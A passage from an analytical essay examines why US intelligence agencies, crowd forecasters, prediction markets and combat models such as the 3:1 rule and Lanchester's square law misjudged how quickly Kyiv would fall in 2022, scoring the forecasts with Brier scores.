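King thought the agencies had missed the Ukrainians' will to fight. That will may differ widely among soldiers, leaders and the population. For example, soldiers may be willing to hold a city that their government abandons. Will also depends on what people expect from others. Sanger told CNN that the Afghan forces, though well trained, would not fight for their country once they doubted American support. Analysts therefore can't count will in advance the way they count tanks, and it may change within days.

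It is unclear how low the agencies rated Ukrainians' will to fight. In March 2022 Berrier told senators the Ukrainians had been "not as ready as I thought they should be" and he had therefore questioned their will to fight. He called this a bad assessment on his part. In May he said it had been his own view, not that of the intelligence agencies as a whole.

Jones supports the May version. He writes that Milley and his colleagues were sure Ukrainians would fight hard to defend their country, but expected Kyiv to fall because Russia had more troops and weapons and because they doubted President Volodymyr Zelensky's leadership. But Jones relies on two newspaper reconstructions, one from August 2022 and one in The Guardian from February 2026. In both, officials were looking back after the Ukrainians had already fought well, when few people would want to admit having doubted them. Milley's casualty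 figures are better evidence because he gave them before the invasion.

The doubts about Zelensky may have mattered a lot. Merchant and Lee report that US intelligence officials were asked in a private briefing, weeks before the invasion, whether he was a Churchill or a Ghani. Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president, had fled the country in August 2021 when his government collapsed months earlier than US agencies had expected. Rebekah Koffler, a former DIA officer, told Fox News that Afghanistan had influenced the forecasts about Kyiv, and a former State Department official thought the agencies might have been overcompensating. Neither offered evidence from inside the agencies, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

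Berrier's March testimony suggests another cause, since he inferred a weak will to fight from Ukraine's poor readiness. Ukraine looked unready partly because its leaders were playing down the danger to avoid panic and protect the economy. They also argued with Washington, which wanted them to move troops from the west of the country to Kyiv. Foreign observers could easily mistake the government's efforts to calm the public for unwillingness to fight.

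There was also evidence that Ukrainians had a strong will to fight. US intelligence had reviewed private polls that suggested strong support for resistance. In Kharkiv, a mostly Russian-speaking city near the border, civilians were learning to shoot. Brad Wenstrup, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, visited Ukraine in December 2021 and watched a ceremony where people read out the names of soldiers killed in the Donbas the day before, which he took as a sign that the country would fight. But polls and ceremonies show what people say before an attack, and an analyst who had just seen Kabul fall had some reason to discount them.

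It matters whether the agencies misjudged will or capacity, because better estimates of will might not have helped much. The chance that Kyiv falls combines two cases:

$$P(\text{falls}) = P(\text{fight}) \times P(\text{falls} \mid \text{fight}) + P(\text{no fight}) \times P(\text{falls} \mid \text{no fight})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks the Ukrainians are 80% likely to fight, and that Kyiv has an 85% chance of falling if they do and is certain to fall if they don't. The chance of its fall is then $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.88$. Learning that the Ukrainians were sure to fight would lower the forecast only to 85%, so almost all of this analyst's error lies in judging what they could achieve by fighting. Whether they would fight and what they could achieve are related questions, though, since an army that fights harder is also more likely to hold. When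 King asked whether will had been an important part of the struggle, Berrier answered, "I think it has been everything."

The agencies began reviewing how they judge both. Haines said that the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, was "looking at different methodologies". Berrier told Senator Tim Kaine that the DIA would start from its relationships with foreign partners, to understand the partners' armies and learn what the partners knew about their adversaries. According to CNN, the review began before the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the agencies a classified letter about the two failures. As of June 2022, the agencies had not announced a timetable for the review.

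Neither Haines nor Berrier pointed to a method that had worked in earlier wars. CNN reporter Katie Bo Lillis said the agencies had essentially been getting will to fight wrong since Vietnam. *Ukraine's Will to Fight* (2023), a master's thesis from the National Intelligence University, a US government school for intelligence officers, covers one war and so cannot validate a method. To validate one, an agency would have to write down probabilities for many armies before they fought and score those probabilities afterward. Simply making every estimate more optimistic would have improved the forecast for Ukraine but worsened the one for Afghanistan.

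### What Moscow and Kyiv got wrong

Russia's leaders also expected a quick victory. Haines told senators on 10 March 2022 that Moscow had underestimated Ukrainian resistance and the problems in its own army, including a badly constructed plan (CQ Congressional Transcripts, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats*, 2022). She thought Moscow had probably expected to win before the United States and NATO could send meaningful military aid.

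Burns added at the same hearing that Putin had wrongly believed his economy was protected from sanctions. According to Jones, Putin was confident partly because he thought European governments would struggle to agree on sanctions. Germany was changing chancellors, France had an election coming, and Europe depended on Russian oil and gas.

These are American accounts of what Russians thought. Haines and Burns did not say whether Russian intelligence had told Putin to expect little resistance or whether he had ignored its warnings. Habits peculiar to Washington can't fully explain the American error, because Moscow also expected a quick victory. Haines also said that the invasion had followed the plan that US analysts expected. Perhaps knowing of Russia's plan for a quick victory made analysts more confident that it would succeed, though nobody has documented this.

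Ukraine's leaders, by contrast, doubted that a full invasion would come. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Zelensky of one at the Glasgow climate conference on 2 November 2021. According to Jones, Zelensky thought the information was too vague and reasoned that the United States would have sent advanced offensive weapons much earlier if the danger were urgent. Later that month Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked US officials for details and got none. French and German officials also wanted more proof, and argued that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place.

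Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, was more accurate. On 20 November he said publicly that Russia would attack in January or February 2022, and that his agency's view of the timing was "almost the same" as the Americans'.

It is hard to tell how far Zelensky disbelieved the warnings, because a president worried about panic would have made calming statements whatever he believed. Jones says that Zelensky and his advisers had to weigh preparing for war against the risk of wrecking the economy, and that they did not dismiss the warnings. Zelensky took the shortage of American weapons as a sign that the danger was not urgent, while Berrier took Ukraine's lack of readiness as a sign that it might not fight.

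### The case for the agencies

Pete Marocco, a former State Department official, told Fox News in March 2022 that the forecasts dated from before the Winter Olympics and that Ukraine had prepared while Russia waited. Milley's briefings came three weeks before the invasion. If his 72-hour estimate assumed an attack in early February, the battle that began on 24 February does not quite refute it. But officials gave Newsweek a 96-hour estimate on the day of the invasion. If both estimates reflect the same line of analysis, the estimate grew by one day in those three weeks. The delay also gave Russia time to bring up more troops.

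Koffler and Marocco also suggested that the estimate might have been a warning meant to prompt action. "Could fall" is how one would phrase a worst case. However, at the briefings where Milley gave his number, administration officials argued against sending Ukraine a lot more military aid, because Russia might use it as a reason to invade. The number was therefore probably not meant to get Ukraine more weapons. It may have been meant to speed up other preparations, such as the refugee planning already under way.

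Daniel Hoffman, a retired CIA officer, pointed out that analysts attach low, medium or high confidence to such judgements. A 72-hour estimate held with low confidence would be much easier to defend than the one the public heard about.

To settle this, the government would have to release the written assessments from the last months before the invasion. They would have to show how likely analysts thought a quick fall was, whether 72 hours was the main forecast or the worst of several cases, and what analysts assumed about the date of the attack, the number of Ukrainian troops near Kyiv and whether Zelensky would stay. Later versions would show whether the estimate changed, and separate judgements of will and capacity would show whether Berrier's May account was accurate. Even then, Milley's number might not appear, because he could have been giving lawmakers his personal opinion.

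### Did the forecasts delay weapons for Ukraine?

King said at the May hearing that with a better prediction "we could have done more to assist the Ukrainians earlier". Mike Turner, the top Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, told Merchant and Lee that the White House had let its own bias lead it toward inaction. Fox News reported that in early February 2022 Ukraine was receiving $200 million in security assistance from the United States and $600 million from Britain and the Baltic states.

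Pessimism may have held back aid, since few governments want to arm a military they expect to collapse within days. But neither King nor Turner named a decision that the forecasts changed, and the administration gave a different reason at the time, that it feared giving Russia an excuse. Jones adds that Milley wanted to keep any war inside Ukraine's borders to avoid fighting another nuclear power.

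Fear of escalation could limit aid even after people stopped expecting Kyiv to fall. In June 2022, two months after Russia had given up on taking Kyiv, the White House had only just agreed to send medium-range rockets and was still trying to predict what Putin would see as an escalation.

The United States sent much more after the invasion, but both explanations predict that, because the Ukrainians had shown that they could fight and Russia no longer needed an excuse to invade. The explanations predict different things only for the first days of the war, when Russia had already invaded and Washington still expected Kyiv to fall. Records of what the White House approved and refused in those days would be much better evidence than King's and Turner's opinions.

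The evidence is stronger for a smaller effect, on intelligence staffing in Ukraine. Several current and former officials told The Intercept that the administration pulled some intelligence personnel out of the country because of the forecasts, and sent them back after Russia failed to win quickly.

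## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Officials and analysts rarely attached a probability to the fall of Kyiv, but forecasting crowds did, and they updated it daily. The largest was on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a probability for a stated event. The site combines the entries into one community forecast, giving recent ones more weight. Its most popular question in the first days of the war was whether Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by 1 April 2022. The forecast reached 90% on the day of the invasion and had fallen to 69% by 28 February. It was 14% on 14 March (Scott Alexander, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, 2022) and 2% a week later (Alexander, *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, 2022).

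In prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. On 28 February, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave Russia a 54% chance of controlling Kyiv on 2 April. Polymarket, which uses real money, had no market on the city itself, but it had one on whether Zelensky would still be president on 22 April. Early in the invasion, the price implied only a 12% chance that he would be.

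The table shows three forecasts as Alexander recorded them, with Brier scores in brackets. The last is from *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). None of the three events happened. The six cities were Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa, Mariupol, Kherson and Kharkiv, and Russia took only Mariupol and Kherson.

| Date (2022) | Kyiv falls by 1 April (Metaculus) | Three of six cities fall by 1 June (Metaculus) | Zelensky no longer president on 22 April (Polymarket) |
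|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 69% (0.48) | 71% (0.50) | 63% (0.40) |
| 14 March | 14% (0.02) | 70% (0.49) | 20% (0.04) |
| 21 March | 2% (0.00) | 53% (0.28) | 15% (0.02) |
| 18 April | closed | 5% (0.00) | – |

The 90% forecast on the first day scores 0.81, and Manifold's 54% scores 0.29. A 50% forecast scores 0.25, so it would have beaten all of these crowds at the end of February. Manifold did better than Metaculus, but their questions differed. Metaculus required Russian control of six of Kyiv's ten districts, while Manifold let the user who posted the question decide how it resolved.

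A crowd's score depends heavily on when its forecasts are scored. Forecasting sites usually average the score over a question's whole life, so a crowd that starts badly can still score well. In mid-March Metaculus forecasters still gave Kyiv a 45% chance of falling in 2022. Yet the crowd's lifetime score on Metaculus' *Will Kyiv be under Russian control before 2023?* is 94.7, because the answer was obvious for most of the year. On this scale, constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100.

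The same applies to Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of Tetlock's research. On that site, 506 people answered Tylerdurden03's question (2022) about whether Zelensky would leave the country or lose office before 25 May. Four of them tied for the best score, 0.207 better than the crowd's, which probably means they gave the event almost no chance from the start. If so, the crowd's score averaged about 0.21 on Good Judgment's scale, which runs to 2, or about 0.10 on the scale used here. That score looks respectable partly because it includes many weeks when Zelensky was plainly staying.

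### How much of the drop was just time passing

A forecast with a deadline should fall as the deadline approaches, even if nobody learns anything about the war. Suppose Kyiv has the same chance *r* of falling on each day. The chance that it falls within *d* days is then

$$P = 1-(1-r)^d$$

On 28 February the forecast was 69% with 32 days left, which corresponds to a daily risk of about 3.6%. At that daily risk, the forecast would have fallen to 48% by 14 March, when 18 days were left. It fell to 14%, which corresponds to a daily risk of about 0.8%. The passage of time therefore explains about 21 points of the 55-point drop, and the other 34 came from forecasters lowering their estimate of the daily risk.

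But hardly anyone thought the risk was constant. People who expected Kyiv to fall mostly expected it within days, so each day the city held was evidence against their view. Suppose forecasters were unsure which of two kinds of war they were seeing. In one, Kyiv has a 10% chance of falling each day, and in the other, Russia can't take it. A forecast of 69% on 28 February then implies a 71% probability that the war is the first kind. If Kyiv is still standing two weeks later, that probability drops to 36% and the forecast to 31%. If the daily risk is 15% instead, the forecast drops to 18%, which is close to the crowd's actual forecast.

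These models are invented, but they suggest that forecasters needed little insight into the two armies to change their minds. A forecaster could have got most of the way to 14% by checking each morning whether Ukraine still held Kyiv.

The change was also less complete than the 14% suggests. In mid-March, Metaculus forecasters still gave Russia about a 39% chance of controlling Kyiv at the start of June. (The question, *Will Russia control Kyiv on June 1, 2022?*, drew 832 forecasters and resolved no.) Many of them seem to have thought that Kyiv could still fall, but later than they had first expected.

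### Did the crowd update too slowly?

In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, Alexander found it suspicious that the forecast probability of Kyiv's fall had dropped almost every day. If a share price did that for twenty days, investors would start betting on further drops, and their bets would end the pattern. He wondered whether forecasters were too reluctant to update, or whether Ukrainian propaganda was so good that they updated too much.

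One of his readers answered by comparing the forecast to one about a radioactive atom. The chance that the atom decays by a given date drops a little each day that it doesn't decay, and jumps to 100% if it does. The same is true of the chance that a city under attack falls by a given date. If the daily risk is 3.6%, a 69% forecast has a 3.6% chance of going to 100% tomorrow and a 96.4% chance of dropping to 67.8%. The weighted average of the two is 69%, so nobody can expect to make money by betting on the drop. A long run of small drops therefore doesn't prove that forecasters updated too slowly, because it is what we should expect if the city holds.

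Crowd forecasts on Metaculus can be slow to change for some obvious reasons. In *Ukraine Post #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on 28 February that old forecasts stay in the average after events have made them out of date. Mowshowitz also suspected that many people simply copied the existing median, and admitted to feeling strongly anchored by it. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster (someone Tetlock's project has identified as consistently accurate), said in a 2022 podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that forecasters have jobs and children and don't get round to updating their forecasts.

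Any trader can move a Polymarket price at once, so old forecasts don't slow it down. Its Zelensky market still fell in much the same way, so the Metaculus formula can't fully explain the pattern. There is some sign that Metaculus lagged, though, since in mid-March it had the fall of Kyiv at 14% while a real-money market had it at 9%.

Mowshowitz thought on 28 February that a 69% chance of Kyiv falling was too high, partly because taking the city by force would be a nightmare. Another argument was that many people had expected Kyiv to fall almost immediately, so its survival should have dramatically raised its chances of holding. If forecasters still gave it only about a third, they must have started at 10% or less. The crowd did give it 10% at the most pessimistic point on the first day. So the crowd may have updated at about the right speed over those four days, and its main mistake may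 have been its starting forecast.

The question about three of six cities is stronger evidence that forecasters were slow to update. Mowshowitz noted that if Kyiv fell, two others almost certainly would too, and that Russia had two more months and some easier targets. The forecast should therefore have been well above the one for Kyiv, but the two were about equal. Over the next two weeks, the Kyiv forecast fell by 55 points and the six-city forecast by one. Forecasters could defend this by noting that Russia was doing better in the south, where it held Kherson and was besieging Mariupol. With both, it would need only one more city, most likely Kharkiv, near the border. But they still gave Kharkiv a 72% chance of falling, as if the Russian army's problems around Kyiv had no bearing on how it would do elsewhere.

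### Why hundreds of forecasters can share one error

Averaging forecasts helps because some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the average is closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts. Averaging does not remove an error that all the forecasters share, however many of them there are.

Statisticians can put a number on this. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have correlation *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

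$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With no correlation, 700 forecasters count as 700. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as $700/350.5$, or about two. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the result can never rise above $1/\rho$, which here is exactly two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 700 to about ten. The same limit applies to crowds that forecast AI.

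Nobody has measured the correlation for Kyiv, and 0.5 is only an illustration, but some forecasters have described where their opinions came from. De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that the experts he was reading mostly agreed that Russia would perform better than it did. He had little outside knowledge to check this with, "so I mostly believed it." He found Michael Kofman especially useful. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who was then a master's student at Oxford, also followed Kofman but deliberately read people who disagreed with each other too. The political writer Richard Hanania named three articles that had persuaded him that something serious was coming, including one by the military analyst Rob Lee.

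This evidence comes from three people, and Hanania's articles were about whether Russia would invade, not how well it would fight. It shows that the errors of a small circle of experts could get into a crowd's forecast, and did get into at least one very good forecaster's, but not how much of the crowd's error came from them. Some forecasters may have reached the same view without reading any expert, since Russia's army was widely reputed to be the world's second best. Forecasters copying one another would also make their forecasts more correlated, whatever the original source. Graubard said it is hard to enter 80% when the crowd is at 10%, because the crowd is usually right.

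Shared information also makes a popular method of improving crowd forecasts less reliable. When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, their average tends to be too close to 50%, so statisticians move it further away. According to *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, a factor of 1.55 had worked best on past Metaculus data. Applied as an exponent to the odds, that factor raises the 69% forecast to 78% and worsens its Brier score from 0.48 to 0.60. Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, who combined several hundred forecasts for Alexander's annual contest, made a smaller adjustment where forecasters agreed closely, since close agreement probably reflects shared information.

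### The crowd did better on the invasion

Metaculus forecasters did much better on whether Russia would invade. According to *Predicting a global catastrophe*, their forecast passed 50% on 18 January, dipped back below it, and then passed 75% on 19 February, five days before the invasion. A forecast of 75% gets a Brier score of 0.06. Graubard was confident earlier, giving a probability of 62% around New Year, 88% at the start of February and 99% a few days before the attack.

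Smaller platforms did worse. Manifold gave a 36% chance of an invasion on 14 February and barely reached 50% before it began. Insight Prediction, a new real-money market, was at 78% on the eve of the invasion. Its founder, Douglas Campbell, later apologized and explained that a single trader had bought nearly all the shares that would pay out if Russia did not invade. On INFER, a site funded largely by the US government, 174 people answered the invasion question, which is now in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. Alexander thought their forecast drifted upward and hardly reacted to the news.

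One reason for the better record is that much of the evidence was public. Russia was moving troops, equipment and even blood supplies, and US officials were saying publicly what they thought this meant. Forecasters also had months to think about it. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the podcast, suspected that people had focused so much on whether Russia would invade that few had thought about how the war would go.

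Still, the invasion and the battle for Kyiv are only two events, too few to establish that crowds predict decisions well and battles badly. A single outcome is mostly evidence against extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. A forecaster who gave Kyiv a 50% chance of falling thought its survival five times as likely as one who said 90% did, which is a fair reason to trust the second forecaster less. Manifold, at 54%, gave survival only 1.5 times the probability that Metaculus did at 69%, which is almost no reason to prefer Manifold, especially after its performance on the invasion.

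The other Ukraine questions add only limited evidence about the crowd's calibration. Whether Kyiv fell, whether three cities fell and whether Zelensky stayed in office all depended largely on whether Ukraine's defence collapsed, so the three bad forecasts of 28 February are closer to one mistake than to three separate ones. Judging a crowd's calibration requires many questions whose outcomes are less closely linked.

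Individual pundits showed the same split as the crowd. Alexander graded eight of them on 28 February, and a quick search found nobody who had predicted both the invasion and the strong resistance. Hanania got a B-minus. He had put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%, and raised it to 95% by the eve of the war. But he had also written that Ukraine would have no insurgency, partly because its birth rate was too low, and he later admitted he had expected something like the fall of Kabul. The highest grade, a B-plus, went to the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch, who had consistently predicted invasion and said less about the fighting.

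These grades are a poor measure of accuracy because Alexander gave them on the fifth day of the invasion, when nobody knew whether Kyiv would hold, and marked people down for insulting those who disagreed. One writer got an F after mocking other forecasters in song. Alexander also observed, more usefully, that people who got a question right often had a political bias that happened to fit the outcome. Hanania and Karlin both saw Russia as strong and the West as weak, which helped them foresee the attack but probably hurt their forecasts of Ukrainian resistance.

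### Did Russian troops enter Kyiv?

On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast for the question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* was about 8% on 11 February. It rose to 97% after the invasion began, was still 92% on 21 March, and ended at 25%. Metaculus then resolved the question as ambiguous, so none of its 760 forecasters got a score.

The same events could give the 92% forecast very different scores, depending on the ruling. If the ruling was yes, the forecast scores 0.01, which is excellent. If the ruling was no, it scores 0.85, worse than anything else in this record. There had been shooting in the streets on the first nights, and accounts conflict about who was involved.

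Insight Prediction had almost the same question as Metaculus, but on 21 March its traders were at 52% while Metaculus was at 92%. The only difference Alexander could find was that Metaculus required one media report of Russian troops in the city and Insight required two. He doubted that this could explain a 40-point gap, but it may explain more than he thought, because the Institute for the Study of War had reported on 25 February that Russian forces were in Kyiv. By March, people were probably forecasting how a referee would read old reports as much as what the Russian army would do next.

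On 8 May, a new question on Metaculus (2022) asked whether the old one would resolve as ambiguous. It attracted 28 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 50%, so as a group they could not predict how the site would apply its own rules.

Dropping such questions seems fair to the forecasters, but it can make a crowd's track record look better than it should. The dropped questions are likely to be about confused events, which are common in war.

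Strict rules solve this problem but can exclude relevant outcomes. Polymarket's rules for the Zelensky market, as listed by Struct, named the Ukrainian president's official website as the source. If the site was down, the rules called for checking it every four hours for a week, then trying other government sites, then the United Nations. This left little room for dispute, but a president who had fled to Warsaw might still have counted as president. Good Judgment Open's version also counted fleeing, which was closer to what US officials were predicting at the time.

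Even a clear conditional question may never produce a score. On 18 March stanulamstan and AlyssaStevens (2022) asked Metaculus users when Kyiv would fall, if it fell in 2022. The city didn't fall, so the question resolved as ambiguous, and the 211 people who had answered didn't learn how accurate their forecasts were.

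## Force counts, combat models and statistics of past wars

Two weeks into the invasion, General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, told a conference that computer models "would have said Russia wins in 72 to 96 hours". He said models can account for weapons but not for discipline, leadership or fighting spirit (Breaking Defense, *Top American generals on three key lessons learned from Ukraine*, 2022).

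Berger named no model and did not say that anyone had run one. His range matches the 72 hours that Milley had given Congress and the 96 hours that officials gave Newsweek, so he may have been attributing the government's forecast to a computer after the fact. In the two weeks before the invasion, the Marine Corps' own university had run a four-day wargame of it. Ukraine's defences north of Kyiv were still holding when the game ended, according to War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*.

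A typical combat model takes in the troops and weapons on each side, a score for each type of weapon, the terrain and how well the defenders have dug in. It uses these to calculate each side's losses and how far the attacker advances per day. Some models also account for the human side of war with a multiplier for troop quality, but someone has to choose that number, and before a war there is little to base it on.

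### Three ratios for one war

Many prewar assessments started from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies counts each country's troops and equipment. In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan gives an example of the resulting comparisons: 900,000 active Russian troops to 209,000 Ukrainian, a ratio of 4.3:1. *The National Interest* reported ratios of about 4:1 in tanks and 10:1 in aircraft.

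Russia could not send all of those people to Ukraine. It had about 175,000 troops at the border against a Ukrainian army of about 150,000, a ratio of 1.17:1. Its strike force had at most 100,000 troops, and counting only those lowers the ratio to at most 0.67:1.

Total strength matters in a war that lasts for years because it limits how many losses each side can replace. A forecast about the first week should depend more on how many troops can attack in that week. Anyone who inferred a quick victory from the 4.3:1 ratio of total strength was using the ratio least relevant to how quickly the war could be won.

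The smaller ratios are also debatable. The 150,000 figure leaves out Ukraine's other services and the volunteers who joined after the invasion began, but it includes soldiers stationed far from any Russian attack. A month into the war, in The Hill's *What US intelligence got wrong on Ukraine*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution counted everyone fighting or directly supporting the fight and got up to 300,000 on each side.

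Counting units instead of people gives equally varied answers. William Sayers, an analyst who modelled the invasion that spring, estimated that Russia had sent about 63 brigades and regiments against 39 Ukrainian brigades, a ratio of 1.6:1. If each Russian unit had sent only one battalion tactical group, the count would be 63 Russian battalions against about 120 Ukrainian ones. Sayers found it hard to believe that Russia had invaded with so few and had any success. US officials had already counted 83 of these groups on 4 February, so 63 is probably too low, but even 83 is well below 120.

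Strachan accepts starting with numbers, which can at least be exact, but he thinks their exactness gives them too much influence over judgements that also depend on morale, intent and will. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly criticises dashboards of national power, which combine weighted proxies into a score and so give "a false impression of clarity".

### The 3:1 rule

An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) traces the rule to the US Civil War. In the US Army's version, a defender facing three times as many troops has an even chance of holding.

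People who apply the 3:1 rule to losses disagree about what it means. The Dupuy Institute, a private group that compiles data on past battles, found three versions: at 3:1, the attacker loses three times as many troops as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

The rule fits the evidence poorly. In another 2019 article, The Dupuy Institute gives the results of 672 engagements fought between 1904 and 1991. Attackers won 55% of the time at ratios between 1:1 and 1.5:1, 83% between 2.5:1 and 3:1, but only 69% between 3:1 and 3.5:1. That dip could easily be chance, since there are only about fifty cases in each group. Commanders also choose when to attack, and one who attacks with a small advantage in numbers often has some other advantage, such as surprise.

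Knowing the force ratio helps little in predicting who wins. Attackers won about 63% of these engagements. A forecaster who gave every attacker a 63% chance would get an average Brier score of 0.234. One who also knew each engagement's force ratio, and the win rate for similar ratios, would get 0.212, about a tenth better. Even this overstates the improvement, because the win rates come from the same engagements the forecaster is predicting.

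Very large ratios are more informative. Attackers with more than eight times the defender's strength won all 22 of their engagements. Gustafson and colleagues give a ratio of 12:1 for the north of Ukraine, so a forecaster who trusted that number and this table would have been almost certain that Russia would win there. But Strachan says that Russia never achieved even 3:1 locally.

Strachan's main objection to the 3:1 rule is that commanders have very rarely had such an advantage, and that 175,000 troops certainly did not give Russia one. This is true, but it doesn't mean the invasion was bound to fail. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a study for the research institute RAND, shows that the rule can hold on each stretch of a front and still be wrong for the front as a whole, because the attacker can concentrate forces. Suppose the defender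 has one unit in each of ten sectors and the attacker has fifteen units. The attacker can send three units to each of two sectors and still have nine to keep the other eight defending units busy. The defender's best answer is to hold troops in reserve and move them quickly to the threatened sectors.

Davis puts the break-even ratio for a whole theatre at around 1.5:1. In mobile combat, where the defender has no particular advantage, it may be 0.8:1 or 0.9:1. Russia's 1.17:1 was therefore too low for attacking prepared defences but more than enough for a war of movement. War on the Rocks notes that the Ukrainian government had decided not to mobilize or move its units into defensive positions before the invasion. An analyst who knew this had some reason to expect a war of movement, and so a Russian success, even without overwhelming Russian numbers.

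### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of attrition during the First World War, and many combat models still use versions of it. Suppose *A* attackers face *D* defenders, and everyone can shoot at the enemy. Each attacker puts *α* defenders out of action per day, and each defender puts *β* attackers out of action per day. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

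Multiplying the first equation by *αA* and the second by *βD* makes their right-hand sides equal. It follows that

$$\alpha A^2 - \beta D^2 = \text{constant}$$

If the constant is positive, the attackers win, because some of them are left when *D* reaches zero. If it is negative, the defenders win. An army's strength in this model is its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, so an army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers four times as effective to fight to a draw.

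With 175,000 attackers, 150,000 defenders and equal effectiveness, the attackers win and have $\sqrt{175{,}000^2 - 150{,}000^2}$, or about 90,000, left. If each defender is 1.5 times as effective as an attacker, the defenders win with about 46,000 left. The defenders win whenever they are more than 1.36 times as effective. Nobody in February 2022 had measured the relative effectiveness of Russian and Ukrainian soldiers anywhere near that precisely, and probably nobody could have.

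The table applies the historical win rates and the square law to the three ratios. The win rates come from single engagements, so they are only a rough guide to a whole invasion.

| Troops counted | Force ratio | Past attackers who won at similar ratios | Ukrainian effectiveness needed for a draw (Russian = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active troops | 4.3:1 | 65% | 18.5 |
| Troops at the border against the Ukrainian army | 1.17:1 | 55% | 1.36 |
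| Strike force against the Ukrainian army | 0.67:1 | 42% | 0.44 |

None of these win rates would justify near certainty that Russia would win. The square law gives much more extreme answers. It predicts a hopeless position for Ukraine if you count all active troops, but a Ukrainian win if you count only the strike force, even if Ukraine's soldiers are half as good as Russia's.

Attrition alone can't explain a forecast of 96 hours either. O'Hanlon points out that armies in a large theatre rarely lose as much as 1% of their total strength in a day. If the Ukrainians started by losing 1% a day and the two sides were equally effective, then under the square law Russia would destroy the Ukrainian army in about 150 days. To destroy it in four days, Russia would have to put about a third of it out of action on the first day. Anyone who forecasts victory in a few days must therefore assume that the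 defenders will collapse or that the attackers will drive past them. Collapse depends largely on the defenders' will to fight.

O'Hanlon thinks a collapse was a credible possibility, since Russian troops could have seized Kyiv or killed Zelensky in the first hours. He thinks the mistake was to present only the pessimistic case, and that analysts should also give a plausible optimistic one, as the Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith had recommended half a century earlier.

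An analyst could also have run the square law with many values for effectiveness to get a probability forecast. For example, if Ukrainian soldiers were equally likely to be anywhere from half to twice as effective as Russian ones, Russia would win in 57% of the runs. The range is invented, but 57% summarizes what the analyst knows better than a single result of 90,000 Russian survivors or 46,000 Ukrainian ones.

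Even so, the square law describes most wars poorly. On a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, the great majority of soldiers can't shoot at each other, and armies usually break or retreat long before they are wiped out. Davis uses the law for its simplicity and says that it does not hold for mobile warfare. The law matches the 3:1 rule only if each defender is nine times as effective as an attacker. With the troops at the border, that assumption gives the implausible result that the Ukrainians destroy all 175,000 Russians and lose only about 12,000 of their own. According to The Dupuy Institute, the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that neither the 3:1 rule nor Lanchester's theory has any empirical support.

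Forecasters still use attrition models. In the war's fifth year, Turchin used one in *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?* to conclude that Ukraine's defeat was inevitable, "barring a Black Swan event". Unlike in February 2022, analysts can now fit such a model to more than four years of fighting, but they still have to guess how many weapons and recruits each side will get.

### A model with troop quality included

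One attempt to model the invasion did include a number for the quality of the troops. In *A Second Independent Effort to use the QJM/TNDM*, Sayers (2022) simulated three days of fighting near Chernobyl, north of Kyiv, using a model based on the historical research of Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel. Russia had a 1.5:1 advantage, but the model gives defenders a factor of 1.3 for terrain and another 1.3 for hastily prepared positions. Dividing 1.5 by both factors leaves about 0.89, so Ukraine was slightly ahead even before Sayers accounted for the quality of its troops.

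Sayers ran the battle three times, with Ukrainian quality equal to Russian quality, 1.2 times as high and 1.5 times as high. In all three runs the Russians failed to cross the river opposite the nuclear power plant. They crossed at the town of Chernobyl, but advanced by at most 2 kilometres a day in the first run, about 1.3 in the second and 0.7 in the third. He concluded that Ukraine needed only competent soldiers to stop the Russians short of their goals, and that the model's results were "entirely consistent" with the war.

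The simulation's results are consistent with Russia's failure, but not with how it happened. In three days the simulated troops advanced a few kilometres, while the real Russian column reached the Irpin, at the edge of Kyiv. Sayers rejected the value of 1.5 because the Russians had taken the power plant quickly, but by that standard all three runs were too favourable to Ukraine. This is partly because his battle was hypothetical. He put two Ukrainian brigades in the Russians' path without claiming that they had really been there.

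Sayers published in late May 2022, after Kyiv had held, and justified the higher values for Ukrainian quality by citing how badly Russian conscripts had fought. His runs show that a model with a quality setting can produce a Russian failure, but not that anyone would have chosen the right setting before the invasion.

### Material strength in past wars

Political scientists have tested material strength as a predictor on large sets of cases. Biddle (2004), in *Military Power*, reports that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, which compares two countries on an index of factors such as population, steel production and military spending, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states end.

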